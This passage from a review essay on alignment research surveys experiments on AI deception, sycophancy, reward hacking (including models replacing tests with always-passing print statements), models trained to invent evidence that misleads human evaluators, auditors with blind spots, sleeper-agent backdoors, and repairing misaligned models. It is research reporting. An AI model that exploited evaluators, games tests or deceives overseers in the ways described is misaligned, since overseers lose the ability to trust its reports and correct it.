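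Xu and colleagues tested the deception model on the same six language models. In a game about a security weakness, each model chose between EXPLOIT and REPORT, with the payoffs given above. The researchers tried 11 detection rates from 0% to 100%, with ten runs of 50 steps at each rate. The models saw their ten most recent results, and the researchers measured deception over the last 20 steps.

A system prompt, the instructions a model reads before anything else, set each model's beliefs. The overconfident prompt described a hacker who puts the risk below 10% and included the words "you rarely update this belief, even after failures". The pessimistic prompt described a cautious security researcher who puts the risk above 90% and included the sentence "Safety is your highest priority". The conflicted prompt contained instructions to estimate the risk from the model's results but keep the estimate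 between 10% and 60%.

The models deceived almost every time with the overconfident prompt, even when detection was certain, and almost never with the pessimistic prompt, even when detection was impossible. With the conflicted prompt, they deceived less often as the risk of detection rose, but often continued to deceive above the critical risk of 45%.

The first two results are what we would expect from models that follow instructions. A model told not to learn from failures didn't learn from them, and a model told to put safety first chose the safe action. The pessimistic prompt changed the model's goal as well as its belief, so we can't tell from the experiment which change kept the model honest. A better test would give every model the same role and goal, vary only the initial estimate of the risk, and let each model revise that estimate.

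The conflicted prompt comes closest to testing what a model learns from experience. Xu and colleagues attribute the remaining deception to optimistic beliefs that honest behaviour never disproves. The short memory could also explain this deception, as in the flattery experiment.

Other simulations suggest that both beliefs and goals matter. In *Law in Silico* (2025), simulated crime rates fell as the punishment described to the agents became more severe. But in the simulated society of AI agents in *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), one agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept committing crimes. It had a profile with instructions to create conflict, and in its reasoning it treated a report against it as more conflict, not as something to avoid. Believing that detection is certain would not deter an agent like this.

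### Attempts to build beliefs into a model

Xu and colleagues propose three ways to build a restriction into a model but implement none of them. Designers could add a separate module that assesses risk and can't output a value below a set minimum. They could include many more examples of failure and caution in the pretraining data. They could also find the circuits that represent the chance of detection and either disable them or hold their values constant. Related experiments have changed what models believe or tend to do, but none has made a model unable to hold a particular belief.

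The separate module would come closest to a true limit. But the part of the system that plans actions would have to rely on the module's output, and further training could teach that part to estimate the risk without the module.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the nearest test of the pretraining proposal in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. About 1% of the training text consisted of synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations. The models then answered questions that offered one aligned and one misaligned action. The extra documents reduced the share of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%, and from 40% to 6% on questions about situations the documents didn't cover. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of pretraining achieved most of the benefit.

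Much of the difference remained after later training on conversations and preferences. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the models chose misaligned actions 9% of the time if their pretraining had included the extra documents and 34% of the time otherwise. Models pretrained on extra documents about *misaligned* AI also chose fewer misaligned actions than the ordinary model after this training, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model's early beliefs determine its later behaviour.

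These documents taught the models how AI systems behave, not that detection is likely. They made misaligned actions less likely but didn't rule them out, as the remaining 9% shows. Tice and colleagues didn't then reward the misaligned actions, so we don't know whether the reduction would survive feedback like that in case B. According to *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), some studies found that the effects of such documents last through reinforcement learning, while another found that they tend to disappear when developers train the model to reason.

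*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) compared ways of giving a 70-billion-parameter Llama model a specific false belief, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. System prompts worked at first, but the model often abandoned the belief when told to think critically or when another model argued against it. Fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic documents usually produced beliefs that held up. This is another reason to doubt that a system prompt can substitute for a built-in limit.

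Even the trained beliefs were fragile when they contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when asked to find errors in a text. A false belief about detection might be similarly fragile if the model had strong evidence against it. The main tests don't settle this, because they challenged beliefs with instructions and arguments, not with a long run of contradictory rewards.

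Slocum and colleagues also tried editing facts directly in the model's weights, but this worked poorly. That result is discouraging for the proposal to alter circuits, although disabling a circuit differs from inserting a fact.

If designers could instil a lasting belief about oversight in a model, that belief would probably affect its behaviour. *Propensities Please* (2026) used synthetic documents to make a cue that oversight was missing more credible to a model. In most runs where the model accepted the cue, it chose the misaligned action.

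### A policy that anticipates retraining

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan study what happens when trainers keep retraining the reward model on fresh labels. The policy moves towards responses that the reward model overrates. The new labels may correct those scores, but by then the policy has moved on to other overrated responses. In the resulting failure, which Gauthier and colleagues call *alignment collapse*, the policy keeps exploiting the reward model's errors and never reaches the behaviour that the labels favour.

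They describe the loop as a *Stackelberg game*, in which one player moves first and the other responds. The policy moves first by producing responses, and the reward model responds by fitting the labels on them. A change in the policy therefore affects its reward in two ways:

total change in reward = change with the reward model held fixed + change caused by retraining the reward model.

Standard training uses only the first term. Gauthier and colleagues show that including the second term is equivalent to adding a correction to each response's score. The correction is positive if training the reward model on that response would raise the policy's average score, and negative if doing so would lower the average.

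Calculating this exactly is impractical for a large model, so they use a simpler correction based on how training on a response would change the score of that same response. If r is the response's current score and U its true quality, and the reward model learns by minimizing squared error, the correction is

−(r − U) × g,

where g measures how easily a training step changes the score. The method, *foresighted policy optimization* (FPO), adds γ times this correction to the reward.

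Suppose one response scores 8 but has a true quality of 3, another scores 3 but has a true quality of 8, and g is 2 for both. With γ = 0.3, the corrected rewards are 5 and 6, so the better response gets the higher reward. With γ = 0.5, they are 3 and 8, which equal the true qualities. This version therefore gives the policy direct information about true quality that standard training doesn't use, and that information could account for much of its advantage.

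Trainers don't normally know a response's true quality, so Gauthier and colleagues also estimate the correction from the last two versions of the reward model. If the latest update lowered a response's score from 8 to 7, the method assumes the score is still too high and lowers it further.

Both versions depend on accurate labels. If labellers overrate flattery, retraining won't lower the score flattery receives, so a policy that anticipates retraining has no incentive to avoid flattery. The full correction could even reward a policy for producing data that makes its future reward model more generous. Gauthier and colleagues argue that anticipation generally helps, but don't prove that it always leads to better behaviour.

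### Collapse with correct labels

In Gauthier and colleagues' main simulation, a policy searched a ten-dimensional space for the point of highest quality. The reward model was a neural network with two layers of 32 units. In each of 4,000 rounds, the policy took 15 steps towards higher scores. The reward model then received the true quality of five new points and trained on the 50 most recent points. Under standard training, the policy first approached the best point and then drifted away. When FPO used the true quality in its correction, the policy ended up close to the best point.

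The labels in this simulation were correct, so bad labels can't explain the collapse. But the reward model was trained only on labels from the last ten rounds, all for points near the policy's recent positions. A small network can fit those points well and still be badly wrong elsewhere, and those errors influence where the policy goes next. Once the policy has moved, the older labels that could have prevented a mistake have been discarded.

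Two changes to the reward model greatly reduced the problem without FPO. A larger network, with 256 units per layer, largely eliminated the collapse. With the small network, the policy approached the best point when the reward model was trained on every label collected so far, but keeping just the last 500 labels did not reliably help. This fits Wolf and colleagues' finding that pooling labels from every round worked best.

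These results weaken the claim that the missing term causes the collapse. The collapse largely disappeared even though standard training still ignored the policy's influence on the reward model. The omission seems to do serious damage mainly when the reward model is too simple or has lost too much of its earlier data. Gauthier and colleagues tested these changes only with standard training, so it isn't clear how much FPO would add to a larger reward model or a full set of labels. Keeping old labels is also simpler than using FPO.

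### The test on a language model

Gauthier and colleagues then trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about a billion parameters, on 500 prompts. For each prompt, the policy wrote eight responses of at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). Standard training picked the response with the highest reward and trained the policy to make it more likely. FPO did the same after adding its correction. The reward model was a smaller language model, and only its final scoring layer could change during training.

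A frozen copy of the original Llama model supplied the "true" preferences, favouring whichever response it gave the higher probability. After training, another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, compared the policies' answers to 817 questions that test whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Share of decided comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with true preferences against standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63% |
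| FPO without them against standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 55% |
| FPO with true preferences against FPO without them | 446 | 232 | 139 | 66% |

In the first result, the two trained models clearly differed, but anticipation may not be the reason. Training with anticipation used the true preferences about all eight responses before choosing one, while standard training used them only to label the chosen response. Because those preferences favour what the original model would probably have written, the correction may also have kept the trained model close to the original. The standard run had no explicit KL penalty for comparison.

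Some of the wins may also come from caution. The judge was instructed to penalize confident falsehoods, and the version with true preferences sometimes declined to answer. For example, it didn't say whether common vaccines permanently alter DNA, a question the standard model answered correctly. Scores on general knowledge were about the same for all three models.

Trainers could use only the version without true preferences in practice, and the evidence for it is weak. Nearly half of its comparisons with standard training were ties. The reported p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.057. Each method had only one training run, so chance could explain part of the difference. However, the estimated correction had the right sign about 93% of the time, which suggests that changes in the reward model contain useful information about its errors.

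Gauthier and colleagues didn't include the original model in the comparison, so the test doesn't show whether standard training made answers worse or FPO improved them more.

Neither version helps much once a policy has settled into flattery, because no correction can select an honest answer that the policy hasn't written. If no honest answers are labeled, the practical version also has little basis for raising their scores, because retraining provides no direct evidence that the reward model underrates honesty.

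## Whether labellers and auditors can be trusted to see the error

Fresh labels and audits can correct a reward model only if the people or programs producing them are right where the reward model is wrong. Most experiments on these tools assume they are. Wolf and colleagues, for instance, treated a simulated labeller's score as the truth. Real judges make mistakes, and collecting more judgments corrects only some of those mistakes.

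### Errors that more labels fix and errors they confirm

*Random error* is unrelated to the response, as when a tired labeller clicks the wrong button. *Systematic error* recurs whenever a response has a certain feature, as when labellers approve of anything that sounds confident. Trainers can ask several independent judges about one response and go with the majority. The table shows how often that majority is wrong.

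| Number of judges | Each judge wrong 30% of the time | Each judge wrong 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 60% |
| 3 | 22% | 65% |
| 11 | 8% | 75% |
| 25 | 2% | 85% |

Random error also leaves the better behaviour with higher approval. If users in case A flip a fifth of their verdicts at random, approval of flattery falls from 60% to 56% and approval of honesty from 80% to 68%. Trainers can still tell that honesty gets more approval, but they need slightly more than three times as many labels.

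In case B, where users approve of 70% of flattering answers and 40% of honest ones, a small sample is more likely than a large one to favour honesty. Honest answers get more approvals by chance about 5% of the time with ten verdicts on each kind of answer, but less than once in 100,000 tries with 100 on each. More labels from the same users only make the preference for flattery more certain, and flattery remains the only steady state.

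Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, found a similar difference in training. They trained two language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and added errors to the program that checked the answers. Moderate random errors slowed learning but hardly changed the final accuracy. Rejecting correct answers in a particular format had much the same effect, because the models learned to avoid that format.

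Systematically accepting wrong answers did lasting damage. When the program accepted answers that were merely close, the models soon gave so many close answers that it accepted nearly every wrong one, and accuracy stalled. Accuracy also stalled when the program accepted anything containing the word "Certainly". When the word was "python", accuracy fell almost to zero, because the models learned to write something that looked like code and make up its output.

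The program's initial error rate did not predict the damage. Training could collapse even if the program accepted very few wrong answers at the start, because the models learned to produce more of the wrong answers it accepted. The program's errors were artificial, so the experiment doesn't show how often real judges have such weaknesses. But it suggests that a judge's accuracy on a policy's current answers is a poor guide to the judge's accuracy on the answers the policy will learn to give.

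### What users like

People may approve of a bad answer because they can't tell it is bad, or because they like it anyway. In the preference data that Sharma, Tong and colleagues analysed, people often seem to like answers that agree with them.

The preference for agreeing with invalid claims depends on who is judging. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' comparison, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured agreement with invalid moral or interpersonal claims, while Community Alignment's annotators didn't. Collecting more votes from Chatbot Arena would measure its voters' preference more precisely without reducing it, but a different group of judges might not share it.

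The GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows how such a preference can get past a company's checks. OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation that tracked sycophancy. Its expert testers worried about the model's tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI later acknowledged that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". The company published no figures for how strongly users preferred the new version or how much each change contributed, so we can't use the episode to measure how biased thumbs-up clicks are.

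Some of the remedies address this bias better than others. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI promised changes to training and to the model's standing instructions. It also said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned a volunteer trial phase before some releases. The tests measure something that user approval doesn't. The volunteers may like the same answers as other users, but they could also report problems that a click can't express. Fortune (2025) reported that experts saw no easy fix and considered sycophancy an industry-wide problem.

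### What evaluators miss

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes errors harder for people to see. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The researchers trained it against either a reward model built for this task or a general one based on Chatbot Arena votes.

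In the other task, a coding model of the same size wrote programs and earned a reward if they passed the two simplest tests available. This was meant to imitate human judges, who in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

The researchers then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. The readers had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. The researchers paid both groups more for correct verdicts and did not tell them whether an answer came from the model before or after training. The table gives the results before and after training, in per cent.

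| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that were wrong | 42.9 → 58.5 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 31.3 → 45.7 |
| Wrong answers that evaluators approved | 41.0 → 65.1 | 46.7 → 70.2 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

Overall approval rose by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points, but the models' accuracy hardly improved. Reduced effort by the evaluators doesn't explain the rise, because the readers used their full three minutes both times and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence for its wrong answers and contradicted itself less often when arguing for them. The trained coding model wrote wrong programs that could pass every test a student came up with.

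An error rate of 58.5% is worse than tossing a coin. If it holds for such readers in general, the majority would be wrong on at least a sixth of the questions, and asking more readers would make the majority verdict on those questions more likely to be wrong.

But the reading results may be weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the training code and found that it cut off each passage after fewer than 500 tokens. According to GPT-4o, 86 to 88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. So the policy usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward models, which weren't given the passage, could judge only whether an argument sounded right.

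Chandna and colleagues re-ran the version with the general reward model. They used a newer Llama model as the policy, let it reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the new model but withheld the passage again, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the proxy reward rose, so the missing passage doesn't explain everything that went wrong in the original.

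They did not re-run the other two versions or repeat the human study. In the programming task, the code had cut off only about a third of the problem descriptions, so that result is less compromised. Wen and colleagues told them the limited information was intentional, because people with little time can't check a long source either. The published paper doesn't mention this choice.

The criticism concerns why the model became misleading and doesn't dispute that the evaluators made mistakes. Training can make a model more convincing but no more accurate when the model can't find the right answer or the reward can't distinguish it from wrong ones. The corrected run suggests this is much less likely when the model has the information needed to answer and the reward is based on the information needed to check the answer.

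### Expert and assisted evaluators

More expertise and time should help people see errors they would otherwise miss, but the evidence so far is mixed. OpenAI's expert testers noticed that something was wrong, but the students who judged the programs knew the language well and still approved nearly half of the wrong ones after the model was trained. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the evaluators' skill or time limit, so we don't know how much greater skill or more time would have helped.

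Another option is to have a second model point out flaws. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tests this with an AI judge in place of people. The researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Under ordinary training, the trained model quickly learned to exploit the judge's errors. When a critic argued against each answer, the judge remained accurate throughout training. Adding the critic recovered 45% of the performance gap, and the improvement lasted for many training steps.

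This is encouraging because the judge was weaker than the policy, as people may be when they judge advanced models. But a critic that shows an AI judge where a proof fails may not help a hurried person as much. The critic can also learn to mislead the judge, which the researchers warn is likely unless training constrains both players.

Expertise or help from a critic does little to correct for people's preferences if trainers keep asking which answer they like. A user who knows that an answer is flattering may still approve of it.

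### Facts and later consequences

Trainers can instead reward answers for being correct. When Wen and colleagues did this, accuracy improved, and the models' remaining errors misled people far less often than after training on the imperfect rewards. To train against flattery, a company could use questions with known answers and have the simulated user suggest a wrong one. But much flattery, such as praise for a business plan or support for an angry message, can't be checked against a known answer.

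Factual checks can also be wrong in ways that a policy learns to exploit. Egashira and colleagues cite a study by Huang and colleagues that compared two kinds of checker for mathematical answers, language models and fixed rules. The language models were more accurate on a fixed set of answers but easier to exploit, and training against them gave worse results.

When a response can't be checked against facts, trainers can collect ratings after the user has seen the consequences. Someone who likes hearing that their business plan is brilliant may rate that praise lower after losing money on the plan. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said that it had relied too heavily on short-term feedback and underestimated longer-term patterns in what users prefer. This supports using delayed ratings, but it is one company's explanation of one release, not a controlled comparison.

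Using later verdicts for only a few answers may not be enough. Suppose that users in case B would later approve of 45% of flattering answers, down from 70%, and 60% of honest ones, up from 40%. These later rates are invented for illustration. If trainers use later verdicts for a share w of answers, approval of flattery is 0.7 − 0.25w and approval of honesty is 0.4 + 0.2w. A learner that can represent both rates, and has tried both answers enough, switches to honesty once w passes two thirds. If the restricted learner has already settled on flattery, it switches only once w passes 80%.

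Delay also slows training, and many consequences never become known. Even when they do, users may not connect them with the chatbot's answer.

### Training that allows for corrupted labels

Some methods are designed to limit the damage from errors in labels. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously*, add an adjustable noise term to each comparison. If labellers usually prefer accurate answers but one label favours a false answer, the noise term can account for that label without a change to the reward model's scores. A penalty of λ per unit of noise keeps too many labels from being treated as errors.

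In ordinary training, a label pulls on the scores with a strength equal to the probability that the reward model had assigned to the opposite verdict, so the most surprising labels pull hardest. Solving for the noise terms shows that they cap this pull at λ.

Chen and colleagues combine this with pessimism and a penalty on length. They prove that their method's error shrinks with more data at the best known rate for clean labels. The noise penalty suits datasets in which a few labels are badly wrong, for example because some labellers were careless or malicious.

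The method can amplify a bias that most labellers share. Suppose 70% of them prefer the flattering answer in every pair. An ordinary reward model learns to predict that flattery wins 70% of the time. With λ = 0.5, we calculate that the label-fitting part of the method raises this prediction to 79%. The method cannot identify which labels are corrupted, so it discounts those that disagree with the majority, which in this case are the honest ones.

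### Auditors with blind spots

Auditors can have biases too. Li and colleagues suppressed hacking with targeted audits, but they assumed that the stronger check was reliable and that its errors were independent of the policy. They acknowledge that a check that consistently misses some errors would push the policy towards those errors, but they did not test such a check.

Errors that are independent of the policy do limited harm. If auditors miss a random 5% of hacks, every kind of hack is equally likely to be caught, and the auditors keep catching 95%. But suppose they always catch one kind, which makes up 95% of hacks at first, and never catch another, which makes up the other 5%. In Li and colleagues' programming experiment, a caught hack received a reward of −2.5 and an uncaught one 3.5. With those rewards, if trainers audit every output and anchor each round of training to the previous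 policy with β = 10, the ratio of undetectable to detectable hacks grows by a factor of e^0.6, or about 1.8, per round. After five rounds, the auditors catch about half of all hacks, and after ten rounds fewer than 5%.

The auditors would find fewer and fewer hacks over those ten rounds, which would look like success. Moya and colleagues prove that even someone who knows a check has accepted some wrong answers can't reliably tell from its record which ones they are. For any method of judging the accepted answers, and any one of those answers, some possibility consistent with the record makes the method wrong about that answer at least half the time.

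Audits avoided this problem in Moya and colleagues' experiment because the auditors had the correct answers. If auditors also approve some wrong answers, the combined record of checks and audits has the same problem, because it can't reveal errors that pass both.

Wen and colleagues' programming task suggests that human auditors' errors may depend on the policy they are auditing. The student auditors wrote their tests after training, so the trained model had never seen them, yet its wrong programs passed them more easily than the original model's. The trained model had apparently learned what kind of test people tend to write.

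### An experiment that would settle the question

The most direct test would train a policy on people's verdicts and measure how often those same people approve its wrong answers as training goes on. Each existing experiment does part of this. Wen and colleagues measured people's errors but trained the models on a substitute for human judgement. The debate experiment tracked the judge used to train the policy, but that judge was a model. Ye and Benton found that after a policy had trained against a proxy grader, the grader generally agreed less with their expert than at the start, even after they had rewritten the grader's instructions using new feedback. Their expert was also a model, and they treated its verdicts as correct.

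Researchers would need questions whose answers they know and the judges don't. The policy would need enough information to answer correctly, unlike the model given the shortened passages. The researchers could randomly divide the judges into two groups. One group would label the policy's latest answers in every round to train it, and the other would judge samples from each round without affecting training. Having several people judge each answer would show whether they make the same mistakes. Separate runs could test quick approval, careful verdicts on correctness, help from a critic and delayed judgement.

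The main result would be the share of wrong answers that people approve in each round. Questions that the policy still gets wrong late in training may be harder to judge, so researchers should compare early and late answers to the same questions, as Wen and colleagues did. Another run, trained on the known answers, would show how much approval of wrong answers rises without pressure to please the judges. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 50%, researchers would need about 390 independent verdicts on early wrong answers and another 390 on late ones.

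If false approval rises only among the people who trained the policy, the policy has learned to exploit their particular weaknesses, and trainers could keep bringing in new judges. If it rises as much among people who did not train the policy, the policy has learned to exploit weaknesses that people share, and new judges of the same kind would make the same mistakes.

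## Whether a learner can be brought back once it has settled

Once someone has seen the error, the trainers need to fix a policy they know is bad. If repair takes few resources and lasts, a company can watch for problems and fix them as they appear. Otherwise, most of the effort should go into prevention.

The published results seem mixed. Wolf and colleagues couldn't rescue some small overoptimized policies with three more rounds of fresh labels, but OpenAI researchers repaired a misaligned GPT-4o with fewer than 150 examples.

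### Where the next round starts

In their experiment on repeated labelling and training, Wolf and colleagues also varied the policy that each round started from. They could restart from the original model, continue from the policy that the last round produced, or interpolate between the last round's starting and final policies by averaging their weights:

new start = (1 − η) × old start + η × old finish.

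With η = 1, this is the same as continuing. A smaller η undoes more of the last round.

Restarting the policy each round worked best. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimized in the first two rounds and did not recover, as their average true reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Restarted policies improved every round with the same number of labels, combined in the same way, so a shortage of labels doesn't explain the failure.

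Interpolated policies improved on average but didn't catch up with restarted ones, and the most overoptimized runs never recovered. Interpolation worked much better with a larger reward model. Wolf and colleagues suggest that a better reward model guides the recovery more accurately and also causes less overoptimization, so part of this gain comes from preventing the problem rather than reversing it.

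The two-action model suggests why interpolation might rescue only the milder cases. Suppose the original model flatters 20% of the time, and averaging the weights also averages the log-odds of flattery. In case A, the restricted learner locks in above 75% flattery. Halfway between the original and a policy that flatters 90% of the time is 60% flattery, so the learner recovers. Halfway between the original and a policy that flatters 99.9% of the time is 94%, so it goes back to flattering. To rescue that policy, the trainers would have to undo about 70% of the change. (This is our own calculation, and it assumes that the learner remembers only its latest answers.)

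Wolf and colleagues used small policies and a very weak KL penalty, which allowed more damage in the first round than many trainers would accept. Their results show that continued training can fail, but not how often it fails after milder overoptimization.

### Why lost variety slows recovery

Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure of continued training to falling *entropy*, a measure of how varied a policy's responses are. Long optimization concentrates probability on a few kinds of response. Reinforcement learning can reinforce a better kind only when the policy produces it, which by then is rare.

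Trainers can avoid this difficulty by writing the good answers themselves and fine-tuning the model to imitate them. If h is the share of honest answers, fine-tuning on honest examples pushes the log-odds of honesty upwards with a strength proportional to 1 − h, which is greatest when honesty is rarest. For reinforcement learning that favours honesty, the strength is proportional to h(1 − h). We calculated how much training each method needs to reach an even split, relative to what the same method needs from a start at 10% honesty:

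| Honest answers at the start | Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning on honest examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 8 | 1.8 |
| 0.1% | 76 | 2.6 |

Wolf and colleagues tried to bring policies back with rewards, while the quick repairs used examples. This difference could explain much of the apparent conflict in the evidence.

### Quick repairs with good examples

OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) took a GPT-4o model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on 6,000 insecure programs and fine-tuned it again on secure code. After 35 steps with four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers to the test questions were misaligned, a single ambiguous case. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned.

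On a broader set of tests, every kind of misbehaviour became less common, but some were still above their original level after 180 steps. The model repaired with health advice also wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code. The researchers warn that light fine-tuning may not fix other kinds of misalignment. Zhang and colleagues, in their 2026 work on training dynamics, also describe realignment as quick, but they cite other researchers rather than testing it themselves.

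A harsher test gave less encouraging results. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 false trivia answers or 6,000 insecure programs. They then fine-tuned each model on the same number of correct answers or secure programs. They tested the models with 320 prompts written to provoke harmful replies, and counted only the most harmful of ten replies to each prompt. A model that replies harmfully 5% of the time would give at least one harmful reply in a set of ten about 40% of the time, so this test can detect harmful behavior that a single reply would usually miss.

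The table gives average harmfulness from 0 to 1. The original models averaged 0.07.

| Fine-tuning data | Model | Misaligned | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| False trivia | GPT-4.1 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| False trivia | Average of three sizes | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Insecure code | Average of three sizes | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Insecure code | GPT-4.1 nano | 0.21 | 0.23 |

The largest model recovered best from the trivia training, and the smallest didn't recover at all from training on insecure code. The researchers also asked the trivia models which actions they would prefer, and the score for harmful intentions fell from 0.92 before the repair to 0.09 after it. Those answers made the repair look closer to complete than it was.

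*An Emergent Mirage* comes closer to testing for relapse. The researchers fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. At first, 40 good examples seemed to realign the model, and it stayed aligned through the second round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the second round of bad advice misaligned the model again.

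### What safety training leaves behind

In earlier work, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) deliberately trained "sleeper agents", models that misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. The triggered behaviour could persist through safety training by supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment*.

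A 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues is closer to the problem of steady states, because the misalignment grew out of the models' own reward hacking in a realistic reinforcement learning pipeline. According to Dubiński and colleagues, later safety training on chat-like prompts removed the misalignment from chat-like tests. But up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the models acted as agents, so a company that tested only conversations would have missed it. The 70% figure is the worst result, not an average.

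Prevention worked better in the same study. *Inoculation prompting*, which uses training prompts that present the hacking as acceptable, reduced the broader misalignment by 75 to 90%.

Dubiński and colleagues looked for a similar gap in GPT-4o. They fine-tuned it on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. They asked it eight ordinary questions, with and without an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which resembled the insecure training data. After 10,000 of the conversation examples, 0.41% of answers with the instruction were misaligned, about ten times the rate without it.

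This is about ten answers in 2,400, so the repair removed nearly all of the misalignment. In earlier work on unrepaired GPT-4o models, prompts that evoked coding raised the rate of misaligned answers from 20% to 65%.

Mixing the good examples in with the bad ones worked much less well. When 20% of the mixture was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the ordinary questions were misaligned, but adding the Python instruction raised this to 22%. One likely reason is that the mixed runs trained on insecure code to the end, while the repaired models had stopped training on it. The 22% result weakens the case for mixing in good examples, which Kaczér and colleagues judged the best preventive defence.

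### Habits that the reward still supports

In most of the quick repairs, nothing was still reinforcing the bad behaviour. The researchers had stopped supplying bad examples, and no reward favoured it. A misaligned steady state, by contrast, produces feedback that keeps reinforcing the behaviour.

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, show that a recovery can be temporary when hacking can still earn reward. They trained two small models on programming problems and let them edit the tests that scored their work. In roughly the first ten steps, the models often rewrote the tests, but their programs usually failed the rewritten tests too. The models then turned mostly to honest attempts. After about step 25, they learned to replace the tests with print statements that always passed, and hacking took over. This happened with all five random seeds for both models.

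At step 20, the models appeared to have reformed. Whether and when they returned to hacking depended on how much reward honest work earned. When the problems were easier, one model kept solving them honestly and never returned to hacking. When the researchers limited how many correct solutions could count towards each training step, both models returned to hacking sooner.

A model that rarely hacks can also be prone to start when it is trained further. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions to number puzzles, about 1.2% of which cheated. The models almost never hacked at first, but a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached a hacking rate of 96% after reinforcement learning with a reward it could earn by cheating. The same model didn't learn to hack during reinforcement learning without the fine-tuning. An 8-billion-parameter Llama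 model never started hacking, even with the fine-tuning.

Blocking individual exploits may not be enough either. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) simulates a society that keeps closing the loopholes a model finds. Many patches addressed only the visible form of an exploit, so the model kept using the same mechanism in a less obvious way. Exploitation persisted unless a patch repaired the reward function itself.

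Relapse seems less likely when later training doesn't reward the bad behaviour. After safety training, Tice and colleagues trained their models further on multiple-choice questions and Python code. They found no drift back towards how the models had behaved at the end of pretraining, although earlier research had predicted this drift.

The results therefore conflict less than they seem to. Good examples can quickly suppress a habit that nothing reinforces, at least on ordinary tests, but a reward that still supports the habit can bring it back. In case A, a recovered learner can stay honest without further help, but in case B, the recovery lasts only until the trainers return to the old feedback. Li and colleagues used audits to reverse hacking from a starting rate of about a quarter. They kept the audits running, so their experiment doesn't show whether the models were in case A or case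 B.

### What each way back costs

Restarting removes the bad habit and everything useful the model has learned since the starting point. Wolf and colleagues needed no extra training to restart, because every round was equally long whichever policy it started from. A company would lose more by discarding months of training.

Trainers may not need to undo all of the training. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) finds that models usually master a narrow task before they become broadly misaligned. A model fine-tuned on insecure code was misaligned after 40 steps, but its version from step 8 performed the task just as well and was still aligned. In the harder cases, stopping early enough to avoid misalignment preserved 75 to 87% of the progress on the task. Saved intermediate versions are therefore valuable if trainers can tell which ones predate the misalignment. OpenAI had such a version in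 April 2025, when it rolled back the flattering GPT-4o.

A restarted model will probably fail again if the feedback that caused the first failure hasn't changed. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a method that repeatedly corrects the reward using human preferences. Under its assumptions, once further corrections stop changing the best policy, that policy does at least as well as a trusted reference policy. One assumption is that the repaired reward agrees with every preference collected, so the guarantee depends on the quality of people's judgements.

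Continued correction keeps more of the model's skills, but not always all of them. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) compares several fine-tuning methods for repairing unsafe models. Direct preference optimization (DPO) generally restored the most safety but made the models less useful. The repair sometimes made models less safe if certain methods had been used to misalign them.

Trainers can also act on a model's internal features. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, brought misaligned models close to their original behaviour by steering single features linked to traits such as sarcasm or deception. Steering requires no retraining, but it has to continue as long as the model is in use.

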